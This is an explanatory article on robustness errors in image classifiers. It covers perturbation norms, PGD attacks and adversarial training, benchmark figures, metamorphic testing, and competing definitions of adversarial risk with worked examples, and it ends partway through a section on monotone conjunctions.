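# Robustness error in image classifiers: when a small change alters the model's label but not the human one

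## Classifiers, small perturbations and human labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training tunes a network's internal numbers, called weights, on many labelled pictures. These classifiers do well on ordinary photographs, but for nearly any photograph that an ordinary network labels correctly, a computer search can find a change that switches the network's label and is too faint to alter what people see in the picture. A *robustness error* occurs when a classifier gives different labels to two slightly different images that people label the same.

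### From pixel values to a label

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving its red, green and blue values. Image files commonly store each number as one of 256 levels, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so neighbouring levels differ by 1/255. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, and networks commonly take its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

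The network passes these values through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between layers, and ends with one score per class. The highest score gives the label. If the scores are 3.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and −1.0 for truck, the label is "cat". The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities (here 62%, 37% and 1%) without changing their order. The cat score is only 0.5 above the dog score, so an alteration that reduces this gap by more than 0.5 changes the label.

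Judging whether a label is correct requires a source of correct labels, which researchers call the *oracle*. In practice, the oracle is the agreed judgement of human labellers, who can answer "no class", whereas a standard classifier returns one of its classes even for pure noise.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Nearby" needs a number. Take a grey picture of just three pixels, with values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and alter it to 0.53, 0.20 and 0.76. The differences are 0.03, 0 and −0.04. A norm turns such a list of differences into a single size, and three norms are in common use:

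- The l0 norm counts the values that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but papers treat it as one.)
- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.03² + 0² + 0.04²: 0.05.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.04.

A *perturbation set* contains the altered images that a definition or test allows. The usual choice is a *norm ball*, which contains all images within a fixed distance epsilon (ε) of the original. In an l-infinity ball, each pixel value can change by up to ε, regardless of changes to the others. In an l2 ball, ε limits the changes to all values combined, so a single value can change by the full ε only if the others stay the same.

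If none of an image's d values changes by more than e, the sum of the squared changes is at most d × e², so the l2 size of the change is at most e times the square root of d. It reaches that limit when every value changes by the full e. For an ImageNet picture and e = 4/255, the limit is 0.0157 × 388, or about 6.1. For CIFAR-10 and e = 8/255, it is about 1.7.

These are the standard l-infinity radii for the two datasets, and the standard l2 radii are much smaller than the converted figures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested ImageNet classifiers at an l2 radius of 2, and the standard l2 test on CIFAR-10 uses 0.5. The corners of the l-infinity ball are therefore at least three times as far from the original image as the edge of the l2 ball. But the l2 ball for CIFAR-10 includes images with one value raised by 0.5, which lie outside the l-infinity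 ball. Neither ball contains the other, and resistance to one kind of change does not guarantee resistance to the other.

### How small changes add up

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They held a trained network's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image's pixel values that would make the network's answer wrong. They repeatedly found changes that people could hardly see. An input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong is now called an *adversarial example*.

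A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), argued that the effect needs nothing exotic. A plain weighted sum already shows it. Let s be the cat score minus the dog score, and suppose it is linear in the pixel values:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

No value may move by more than e. s falls the most when each value with a positive weight drops by e and each value with a negative weight rises by e. Each of these changes lowers s, and the total drop is e times the sum of the absolute weights.

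Suppose every weight has absolute value 0.01 and a random sign, and e is 4/255. With three pixel values, s moves by 0.0157 × 0.03, about 0.0005, which is far too little to close a gap of 0.5. With 150,528 pixel values, each changed by the same amount as before, s moves by 0.0157 × 1,505, about 23.6.

One might reply that with so many pixels everything gets bigger, including the ordinary ups and downs of the score. It does, but far more slowly. Random noise of the same size per value moves s by only about 0.06, because most of the contributions cancel, which is why a grainy sensor rarely does what a chosen perturbation does. And if pixel values varied independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.25, s itself would vary by only about 1. (Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so the true contrast may well be less stark.)

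Close to a given picture, a deep network's scores are roughly linear in the pixel values, even though the network as a whole is not linear. The gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each pixel value, then serves as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack that computes the gradient and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the model's error.

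It remains open whether linearity fully explains these errors. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account. They sampled images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and found that these vary substantially in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, natural pictures of a class vary in about 10. A set that spreads in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, so a small change to a picture of a dog will move it into the network's "cat" region. The argument that high dimension implies short distances relies on a toy model with ellipsoids, but across 18 networks the less robust ones had higher-dimensional sets, as the account predicts.

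### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

A single step is a crude attack because the gradient changes along the way. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps to increase the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point in the norm ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
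3. Move each value by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

This is the l-infinity version of the attack, which increases the loss despite the word "descent" in its name. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses typical settings, with ε of 8/255, a step size of ε/10, and runs of 20 or 100 steps. A pixel value of 0.500 can then range from 0.469 to 0.531. Ten steps in one direction move it from the middle of that range to the edge, and twenty move it from one edge to the other, so the extra steps in a run of 100 give the attack room to change direction.

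*Adversarial training* builds the attack into the training. As Wang and colleagues write it, the aim is to find the weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ its label, δ the perturbation, f_θ the network and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each picture that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered pictures. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so a few steps of PGD are used to approximate it, an approach that Aleksander Madry and colleagues established in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018).

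Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the method takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by using one PGD step on shrunken pictures for most of the training and three steps at full size for a short final stage. The method also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. When they raised the number of steps in the final stage from one to three, that accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%, while accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 50.6% to 52.5%.

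### Estimating robust accuracy

Ideally, *robust accuracy* would be the share of test pictures for which the network gives the correct label everywhere in the norm ball. No computer can check this by brute force, because at 4/255 each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture has up to nine possible levels, which gives too many combinations to test. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the pictures that the network still labels correctly.

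The customary set of attacks is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the usual loss;
- the same procedure with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches another class;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and tries out random square patches.

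A picture counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly unaltered and all four attacks fail.

As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the resulting figure is an upper bound on the true one, since a better attack may succeed where these four failed. For example, RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such tests, lists one CIFAR-10 model at 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack fitted to its design. That model has an added operation, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside the network. The stronger attack replaces MeanSparse with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Another model on the list fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

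Plain PGD gives an even looser upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack for four robust ImageNet models on 1,000 pictures. Accuracy is lower under AutoAttack for all four: 42.2% against 46.5% after 100 PGD steps for the weakest model, and 62.3% against 63.9% for the strongest.

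Some training methods make it possible to prove mathematically that no perturbation in the ball changes the label, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One small network on the RobustBench list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The leading models have no such close bounds.

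### Where the scores stand

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary ones and noted that the newest robust model dates from 2024. The table shows his ImageNet figures alongside the leaderboard's, and includes the CIFAR-10 list as of April 2026. All radii are measured in the l-infinity norm.

| Test | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Source |
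|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), 8/255 | Top entry | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Top entry | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The ordinary network has zero robust accuracy, meaning that for every test picture it labels correctly, the attacks find a change that makes it wrong. The best CIFAR-10 model, whose training included 300 million synthetic images, is nearly as accurate as the ordinary network on unaltered pictures. But its robust accuracy is 20 points lower than its accuracy on unaltered pictures, so for at least one test picture in five, it labels the original correctly and a slightly altered version incorrectly. For the best ImageNet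 model, the figure is about one in six, at half the radius. That model also contains the MeanSparse operation, so its robust accuracy of 62.12% may be somewhat too high, as the CIFAR-10 figure was.

Larger training runs have achieved higher robust accuracy on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% at 4/255 with a billion-parameter network and more than a billion web images. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%, also under AutoAttack. The difference of about half a point is smaller than the sampling error alone, which is about 0.6 of a point on the standard ImageNet test of 5,000 pictures.

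Robust models are less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unaltered pictures, but this is easy to miss because papers on robust models tend to compare them with one another. Bunzel puts the leading robust ImageNet model 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier on such pictures. Part of that gap reflects weaker network designs. When he compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same or the nearest standard design, the average gap was 8.5 points.

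All these percentages are computed without asking people to label the altered images. The test set stores one label for each original image, and the scoring applies it to every altered copy, just as yᵢ in the training formula stays the same for every δ. This is correct only if the class is a *human-invariant property*, meaning that people would judge it unchanged under every change the ball allows. For some benchmark images, they would not.

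## Why a changed label counts as an error

The argument for calling a changed label an error concerns a pair of pictures, and it holds even if nobody has recorded what either one shows. The robust accuracies above, by contrast, depend on a label stored with each original picture.

Write f(x) for the classifier's label for picture x, g(x) for the oracle's label, and S(x) for the perturbation set of x. The pair x, x′ is a robustness error when all of the following hold:

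- x′ lies in S(x);
- g(x) = g(x′), and this shared answer is a class rather than "no class";
- f(x) ≠ f(x′).

### The argument and its proof

The argument has three premises.

1. The correct label for a picture is the one people give it.
2. People give x and x′ the same label.
3. The classifier gives them different labels.

The classifier is therefore wrong on at least one of the two pictures. If it were right on both, f(x) would equal g(x) and f(x′) would equal g(x′). Since g(x) = g(x′), the classifier's two labels would then be equal, but they differ.

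Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" and a slightly noisy copy "dog". If both pictures show a cat, the copy's label is wrong. If both show a dog, the original's label is wrong, and if both show a fox, both labels are wrong. A person who can't identify the animal can therefore still know that there is an error, as long as they can tell that the noise did not change which animal the picture shows.

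The proof works with any source of labels, such as a panel of vets, provided that source assigns both pictures to the same class. It therefore does not depend on whether human labels are the right standard, which researchers dispute.

The proof also doesn't require x′ to be close to x. Two photographs of different cats satisfy the same three premises if the model labels one "cat" and the other "dog". Closeness matters because it gives a reason to believe that people's labels match. Someone has to look at two unrelated photographs to check this, but a tester can usually assume it for a copy in which no pixel value has moved by more than 1/255, so a computer can produce thousands of such pairs from unlabelled pictures.

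### Testing without known answers

Software engineers have used this kind of reasoning since the 1990s, because many programs have no practical way to check whether an output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A tester can run the program both ways, and if the distances differ, at least one of them is wrong. The shortest distances from x to a stop on the route and from that stop to y must also add up to the total.

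A rule of this kind is a *metamorphic relation*, which *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) describes as a "necessary property" linking several inputs and their outputs. For an image classifier, the relation is that a change to the image must not change the classifier's label if it doesn't change the human one.

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues applied the idea to YOLO v4, a program that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. They added random noise with a variance of 0.001 to a street scene. YOLO then labelled a sign as a traffic light and detected a car it had missed in the original.

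The limit on how much noise people would fail to notice came from a formula that estimates how visible a distortion is. For this scene, the formula gave a variance of 0.067, which looks far too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about 0.26, which anyone would see. The noise in the test had a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the test does not depend on whether people would miss noise near the limit.

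### Hard cases

YOLO found the car only in the noisy picture, which is an odd kind of failure because the noise improved the result. A classifier can fail in the same way if it labels a cat "dog" and a perturbed copy "cat". This pair is a robustness error, though the wrong label is the one on the original. Comparing the two labels shows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

Sometimes the model's label is wrong both before and after the change. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, illustrate their method with three photographs and two copies of each at altered brightness. ResNet50, a standard network, labelled one of the three originals and two of the six copies correctly, so its accuracy was 33% on both. Five of the six copies kept the label of their original. The sixth must have gone from one wrong label to another, because only one copy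 would have been correct if it had lost a correct label, and three would have been if it had gained one.

In this example, ResNet50 met the first of two requirements that Hu and colleagues define but failed the second. The first, *correctness-preservation*, means that accuracy on the altered pictures is no lower than on the originals. The second, *prediction-preservation*, means that the network keeps its labels as often across the whole range of changes that people tolerate as it does under the slightest changes. Only the first requires known labels to check. Both requirements are averages, so accuracy stays the same when one wrong label becomes right and one right label becomes wrong, even though both changes are robustness errors.

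Averages can hide changes in human answers too. In the study that measured the tolerated ranges, about 2,000 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second and said whether each contained a car. For contrast changes to ImageNet photographs, people's accuracy held up to 0.77 on a scale of visual change from 0 to 1, but agreement between the labels for originals and altered copies dropped at 0.28. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, so these results compare groups of people and do not show that any one person changed their mind.

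People can disagree about a picture's class and still agree that a small change did not alter it. Suppose three people out of five see a wolf in both the original picture and the changed copy, and the other two see a husky in both. A classifier that switches from "wolf" to "husky" is wrong at least once by everyone's standard. Now suppose all five see a wolf in the original but only three see one in the copy. If a simple majority decides the class, the labels still match. If the oracle requires four votes out of five, the copy has no class and the pair is excluded. The number of robustness errors therefore depends partly on how much agreement the oracle requires.

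Some label changes are legitimate. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Gain* that an input may lie on the border between two classes, so that a small change rightly moves it across. In one of their examples, which are sentences rather than images, an attack added the words "cram cheesy" to a line that praised an actor's best screen work, and the classifier's probability for "positive" fell from 1.00 to 0.34. The line may well have become less favourable, in which case people would also label the two versions differently and there is no robustness error.

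The definition also avoids a paradox because some pictures are borderline. Moving each pixel value by at most one level per step turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog in at most 255 steps, none of them visible. If an invisible change could never alter the correct label, the final photograph would still have to be labeled a cat. But the pictures in the middle are blends on which people would not agree. A good classifier has to change its label somewhere, and it can do so among these blends without making a robustness error.

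A perturbation that lowers the model's confidence but leaves its label unchanged is not a robustness error, because the definition requires the label to change. In the earlier example of a cat picture, moving the cat score from 3.1 to 2.9 and the dog score from 2.6 to 2.8 lowers the probability of "cat" from 62% to 52%. The label is still "cat", although a slightly larger change would produce an error. Henderson and colleagues suggest dividing the change in output by the change in input, where the output change can be either a step (the label changes or does not) or a distance between probabilities. The distance registers a fall in confidence that the step misses, but it does not show whether either label is wrong.

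People cannot always name the correct label, but they may still be able to tell that it should not change. ImageNet has separate classes for the Norwich terrier, whose ears stand up, and the Norfolk terrier, whose ears fold over. Most people cannot name either breed, but they can see that faint noise has not changed the dog, so a classifier that changes its label has made an error. But if the ears are folded in a copy of a Norwich terrier image, someone who does not know that the ears matter may say "same breed" when a classifier would be right to switch its label. The oracle for such pairs has to be someone who knows the breeds.

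### Invisible, unimportant and label-preserving changes

Writers on robustness often fail to separate the claims that people cannot see a change, that they see it but keep their label, and that the correct label stays the same. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 380 papers, concludes that robustness is "ill-defined". It describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, but then defines an adversarial example as an input close to a valid one for which the output differs. An input can be close by some numerical measure and still look different, and neither description requires the correct label to stay the same.

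*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) separates *indistinguishable* perturbations from *content-preserving* ones. As an example of a content-preserving change, someone who illegally streams a boxing match may crop the picture, or film a television screen, to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. Viewers notice the change but do not mind, because it is still the same match. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. They also note that whether people can distinguish two pictures depends on how long they look and how motivated they are to find a difference.

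Except with borderline pictures, people have no reason to change their label if they cannot see a change. They may also keep their label when they can see one, as the boxing match shows. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude in their YOLO paper that once a tester has shown that a type of change is invisible, the model's output must stay the same, while each type of visible change needs its own argument.

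The claim that the correct label is unchanged can be true or false independently of both claims about people. Henderson and colleagues mention malicious software, which remains malicious however well its author disguises it. Pictures rarely have such an independent fact to determine their label. The correct label has to depend on what the picture still shows. If it depended on what stood in front of the camera, a photograph of a Norwich terrier would still be correctly labelled "Norwich terrier" after someone had darkened it to solid black, and no classifier could be expected to find that label. Researchers therefore turn to people to supply the correct label. If people are the standard, "people keep their label" and "the correct label is unchanged" mean the same thing. The two claims differ again if a small change can mislead people about what a picture shows.

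### Dividing the perturbation set

A norm ball may contain changes that people ignore alongside changes that alter their answer. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, divide it accordingly. With the notation used here, their two sets are:

OI(x) = { x′ in S(x) : g(x′) = g(x) }

OS(x) = { x′ in S(x) : g(x′) ≠ g(x) }

The *oracle-invariant* set OI(x) contains pictures that the oracle labels the same as x, and the *oracle-sensitive* set OS(x) contains pictures that it labels differently. A robustness error is a picture in OI(x) that the classifier labels differently from x. For a picture in OS(x), the classifier should switch to the oracle's new label, because giving it the same label as x guarantees a mistake on at least one of the two. Addepalli and colleagues set no requirement for pictures that the oracle cannot label.

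Whether a change also alters the human label matters in training. Ordinary PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16/255 gave 64.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 81.1% at 8/255. The researchers who reported these results attribute the drop to conflicting requirements, because at the larger radius a perturbed frog can look partly like a deer, but the network is still trained to label it "frog". This probably does not explain the whole drop, since a larger radius also allows more changes that the network has to resist even though people see the same thing.

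Their remedy trains the network differently on the two kinds of picture. Asking people to sort the pictures during training would be far too expensive, so they generate oracle-invariant examples with an attack that also keeps a computed measure of perceptual difference low. For oracle-sensitive examples, they use strong attacks on the network itself and take its own prediction in place of the human label. The training therefore relies on substitutes for the human judgments that define the two sets.

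Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, proposes to drop the norm ball altogether. He calls x′ an adversarial example for x when

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

and he assumes that the classifier is right about x. This covers rotation, blur and rescaling as well as faint noise. It excludes the case in which a perturbation corrects a mistake, because the classifier has made no mistake on the original.

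Taken literally, the formula is too broad. If x is a photograph of a cat, every other photograph of a cat has the same oracle label, so every misclassified cat photograph would be an adversarial example for every correctly classified one. Robustness errors would then be indistinguishable from ordinary errors. The definition still needs a perturbation set, even if that set includes far more than a norm ball does.

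Borji suggests comparing classifiers with people by plotting the accuracy of each against the size of the change. Both curves fall as the change grows, and the gap between them shows where a classifier fails while people still succeed. His curves are hypothetical. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measured people and networks over a continuous range of distortions and found a larger gap than earlier tests had, especially for blur.

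In this proposal, a classifier's response is correct when it agrees with an oracle, whose answers may come from experts or physical measurement but not from the average person. For the terriers, Borji would therefore accept the breeder's label. Human responses serve only as a comparison, and he calls it "irrelevant" whether the classifier agrees with them.

### Invariant and equivariant outputs

A harmless change to an image should leave the class label the same, but it should sometimes change other outputs. If a car moves 40 pixels to the right in a picture, an object detector should still label it "car" and draw a box of the same size, but the box should move 40 pixels to the right. Hu and colleagues call the class and the size of the box *invariant* under this change and the position of the box *equivariant*, meaning that it has to change by a corresponding amount. Added noise should not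 change any of the three. A robustness requirement in their sense therefore specifies a type of change, a range for its strength and, for each output, whether it should stay fixed or change correspondingly.

A classifier that always gives the correct label has f equal to g, so its label changes only when the oracle's does. This invariance is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, because a classifier can give x and x′ the same wrong label. For example, a classifier that returned "cat" for every picture would never commit a robustness error.

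Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, work out which errors invariance tests miss in models that answer questions about charts. Suppose a model always reads a bar's height as 5 too high. It answers 45 for a bar of height 40, and it answers 45 again after the colours or fonts change, so an invariance test doesn't detect the error. If the data are doubled, the bar's height becomes 80 and the model answers 85. A correct reader's answer would have doubled, but twice 45 is 90, so the tester can detect the error without knowing the bar's true height.

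Doubling the data also misses some errors. A model that always reads 10% too high answers 44 when the true value is 40 and 88 when it is doubled to 80, so its answer doubles as expected. Adding 10 to the data instead catches the error, because the model answers 55 rather than the expected 54. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that an edit misses an error exactly when the error and the expected change give the same answer in either order. Restyling a chart should not change the answer, so it misses every error that is unaffected by style.

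They also tested one model on 900 chart questions, and 97 of its answers were wrong but stayed largely the same across restyled versions. Tests with edited data flagged 53.6% of these, but also 14% of the correct answers. For 28 of the 97, no edit produced a mismatch.

Tests that only compare a classifier's labels with each other can miss errors. A classifier that labels every cat "dog" and every dog "cat" would pass every invariance test on pictures of cats and dogs. It would also pass an equivariance test in which someone replaces the cat in a picture with a dog, because its label would change, as a correct label would. Checking its label for one picture against the known label would reveal the error.

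## Four ways to define the error rate, and where they disagree

One pair of images can show that a classifier has made a mistake, but comparing classifiers requires an error rate, which is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation produces a failure. Researchers count different things as failures, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is no universally agreed definition. A classifier that is never wrong can have an error rate of 0% under one definition and 100% under another.

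### What to compare the new label with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what each one compares with the classifier's label for the perturbed input. As before, f is the classifier, g the oracle and S(x) the perturbation set, which includes x itself. P is the probability over randomly drawn inputs x. The three error rates, or "risks", are then:

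- *Prediction-change risk:* P[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in S(x) ]
- *Corrupted-instance risk:* P[ f(x′) ≠ g(x) for some x′ in S(x) ]
- *Error-region risk:* P[ f(x′) ≠ g(x′) for some x′ in S(x) ]

Prediction-change risk compares the classifier's label for the altered input x′ with its label for x, so it needs no correct labels. Corrupted-instance risk treats x′ as a damaged copy of x and compares the classifier's label for x′ with the correct label of x. This is the robust error rate that benchmarks estimate, equal to 100% minus robust accuracy. Under error-region risk, every input has its own correct label, and an attack succeeds if it changes x into an input that the classifier mislabels.

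*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives two of these more descriptive names. It calls corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" risk, because the classifier must give the correct label of x throughout the ball. It calls error-region risk "exact in the ball" risk, because the classifier must match the oracle at every point of the ball.

The definition of a robustness error leads to a fourth rate, the share of inputs that form a robustness error with at least one neighbour:

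- *Pairwise risk:* P[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) and g(x′) = g(x) for some x′ in S(x) ]

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proposed a slightly stricter version in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. It adds the condition f(x) = g(x), which Borji's definition also assumes, so a mistake on x itself counts only as an ordinary classification error.

All these rates agree if two assumptions hold. *Initial correctness* means that the classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly, so f(x) = g(x), which makes prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk equal. *Truth proximity* means that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label, so g(x′) = g(x), which makes corrupted-instance and error-region risk equal. Diochnos and colleagues think both assumptions are reasonable when the original and perturbed images look alike to people and the classifier labels the originals correctly, but neither holds in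 general. No real benchmark model satisfies initial correctness, and even the top robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard mislabels about one in five unperturbed images.

### A worked example

Let x be a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. Its true label is 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and a perturbation can move x by up to ε = 0.1. The range has length 2, so an interval of length 0.2 contains 10% of the inputs. The table compares three classifiers: the true rule, a rule that outputs 1 only when x is above 0.05, and a constant classifier that outputs 1.

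| Error rate | True rule | Threshold at 0.05 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, no perturbation | 0% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Prediction-change risk | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Corrupted-instance risk | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Error-region risk | 0% | 12.5% | 55% |
| Pairwise risk | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Suggala and colleagues' version | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The true rule switches its label at 0, so a perturbation can change the label of any input between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of length 0.2 that contains 10% of inputs. Since the rule labels x itself correctly, its corrupted-instance risk is also 10%. But its error-region risk is 0% because it is never wrong, and its pairwise risk is 0% because the true label changes whenever the rule's label does.

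The classifier with its threshold at 0.05 mislabels inputs between 0 and 0.05, which are 2.5% of all inputs. Its prediction can change for any input within 0.1 of the threshold, from −0.05 to 0.15, so the prediction-change risk is 10%.

We can compute corrupted-instance risk separately for each true label. An input above 0 fails if it can reach 0.05 or lower, which it can from anywhere up to 0.15. An input at or below 0 fails if it can get above 0.05, which it can from anywhere above −0.05. These intervals have lengths 0.15 and 0.05, which together again give a risk of 10%.

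For error-region risk, the perturbed input must land between 0 and 0.05. Any input between −0.1 and 0.15 can be moved there, and that interval has length 0.25, so the risk is 12.5%.

A pairwise failure needs two points on the same side of 0 that the classifier labels differently. The classifier gives every point below 0 the label 0, so both points must lie above 0. Inputs between 0 and 0.05 can move up past the threshold, and inputs between 0.05 and 0.15 can move down to it. These two intervals have a total length of 0.15, which gives an error rate of 7.5%. Suggala and colleagues would leave out the inputs between 0 and 0.05, which the classifier already gets wrong, and count 5%.

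The constant classifier never changes its label, so its prediction-change and pairwise risks are both 0%. It is wrong on every input at or below 0, which makes its corrupted-instance risk 50%. A perturbation can also move inputs between 0 and 0.1 into the region where it is wrong, so its error-region risk is 55%.

### What each rate misses

A classifier that always predicts the same class has the lowest possible prediction-change risk but is useless. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects consistency as a standalone measure for this reason, since such a classifier's accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. With equal numbers of pictures in each class, that is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Pairwise risk has the same weakness, so it has to be reported alongside accuracy on unaltered pictures.

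Corrupted-instance risk is the same for the true rule and the misplaced threshold. It counts legitimate label changes as errors and misses a kind of real error. For example, when an input moves from 0.05 to −0.05, the constant classifier should change its answer from 1 to 0. It still answers 1, and corrupted-instance risk counts 1 as correct.

Error-region risk ranks the three classifiers correctly, but it adds together different kinds of failure. Of the 12.5% for the misplaced threshold, 7.5 points come from inputs above 0, the same inputs that pairwise risk counts. The other 5 points come from inputs between −0.1 and 0. A perturbation can change the true label of these inputs to 1 while the classifier still outputs 0, so the classifier fails because its label did not change.

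A standard classifier assigns a class to every picture, even one that people cannot label. Taken literally, error-region risk would therefore count a failure for every original with such a picture in its perturbation ball, however good the classifier is. Pairwise risk excludes such pictures.

### Natural error and boundary error

*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) defines failure under corrupted-instance risk in two parts.

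An input x counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels x or gives a different label to some point in the ball around x. This definition is equivalent to corrupted-instance risk. If the classifier mislabels x, then x already counts as a failure under corrupted-instance risk, with x′ = x. If it labels x correctly, both definitions count a failure exactly when the label changes somewhere in the ball.

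Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as a sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its label changes. In the worked example, their sum is 0 + 10 for the true rule, 2.5 + 7.5 for the misplaced threshold and 50 + 0 for the constant classifier. For the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, it is 6.32 + 19.97 = 26.29%.

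Boundary error can include legitimate label changes. Of the threshold's 7.5 points of boundary error, 5 come from inputs between 0.05 and 0.15, where a perturbation can change the classifier's label without changing the true one. The other 2.5 come from inputs between −0.05 and 0. A perturbation can change the classifier's label for these inputs only by moving them past 0.05, where the new label is correct. The benchmark figure of 19.97% could include both kinds, and the sum does not show how much of each.

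Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on this split. For two classes, with labels y of −1 or +1 and a score f(x) whose sign gives the classifier's label, it minimises the average of

φ( f(x) · y ) + max over x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ )

Here φ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative. The first term is large when the classifier mislabels the original picture, and the second is large when the scores for x and x′ have opposite signs. The correct label y appears only in the first term, so the second is a smooth substitute for prediction change. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most about 47% for earlier defences in the same setting.

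### Monotone conjunctions

On the line, the definitions differ by a few points for a nearly correct classifier. Diochnos and colleagues found a much larger difference in a problem that is almost as simple. Each input is a string of bits, and each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true rule is a *monotone conjunction*, which outputs 1 exactly when every bit on a certain list is 1. The learned rule is also a monotone conjunction, but its list may be wrong. The attacker flips bits, and robustness is the average number of flips needed to cause a failure.

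Suppose the learned list has k bits and the true list has m. Diochnos and colleagues proved that:

- under prediction change, robustness is k/2 + 1/2ᵏ;
- under the corrupted-instance definition, it lies between k/4 and k + 1/2;
- under the error-region definition, it lies between one sixteenth of the smaller of k and m and that smaller number plus 1, unless the two lists are identical, in which case no number of flips causes an error.

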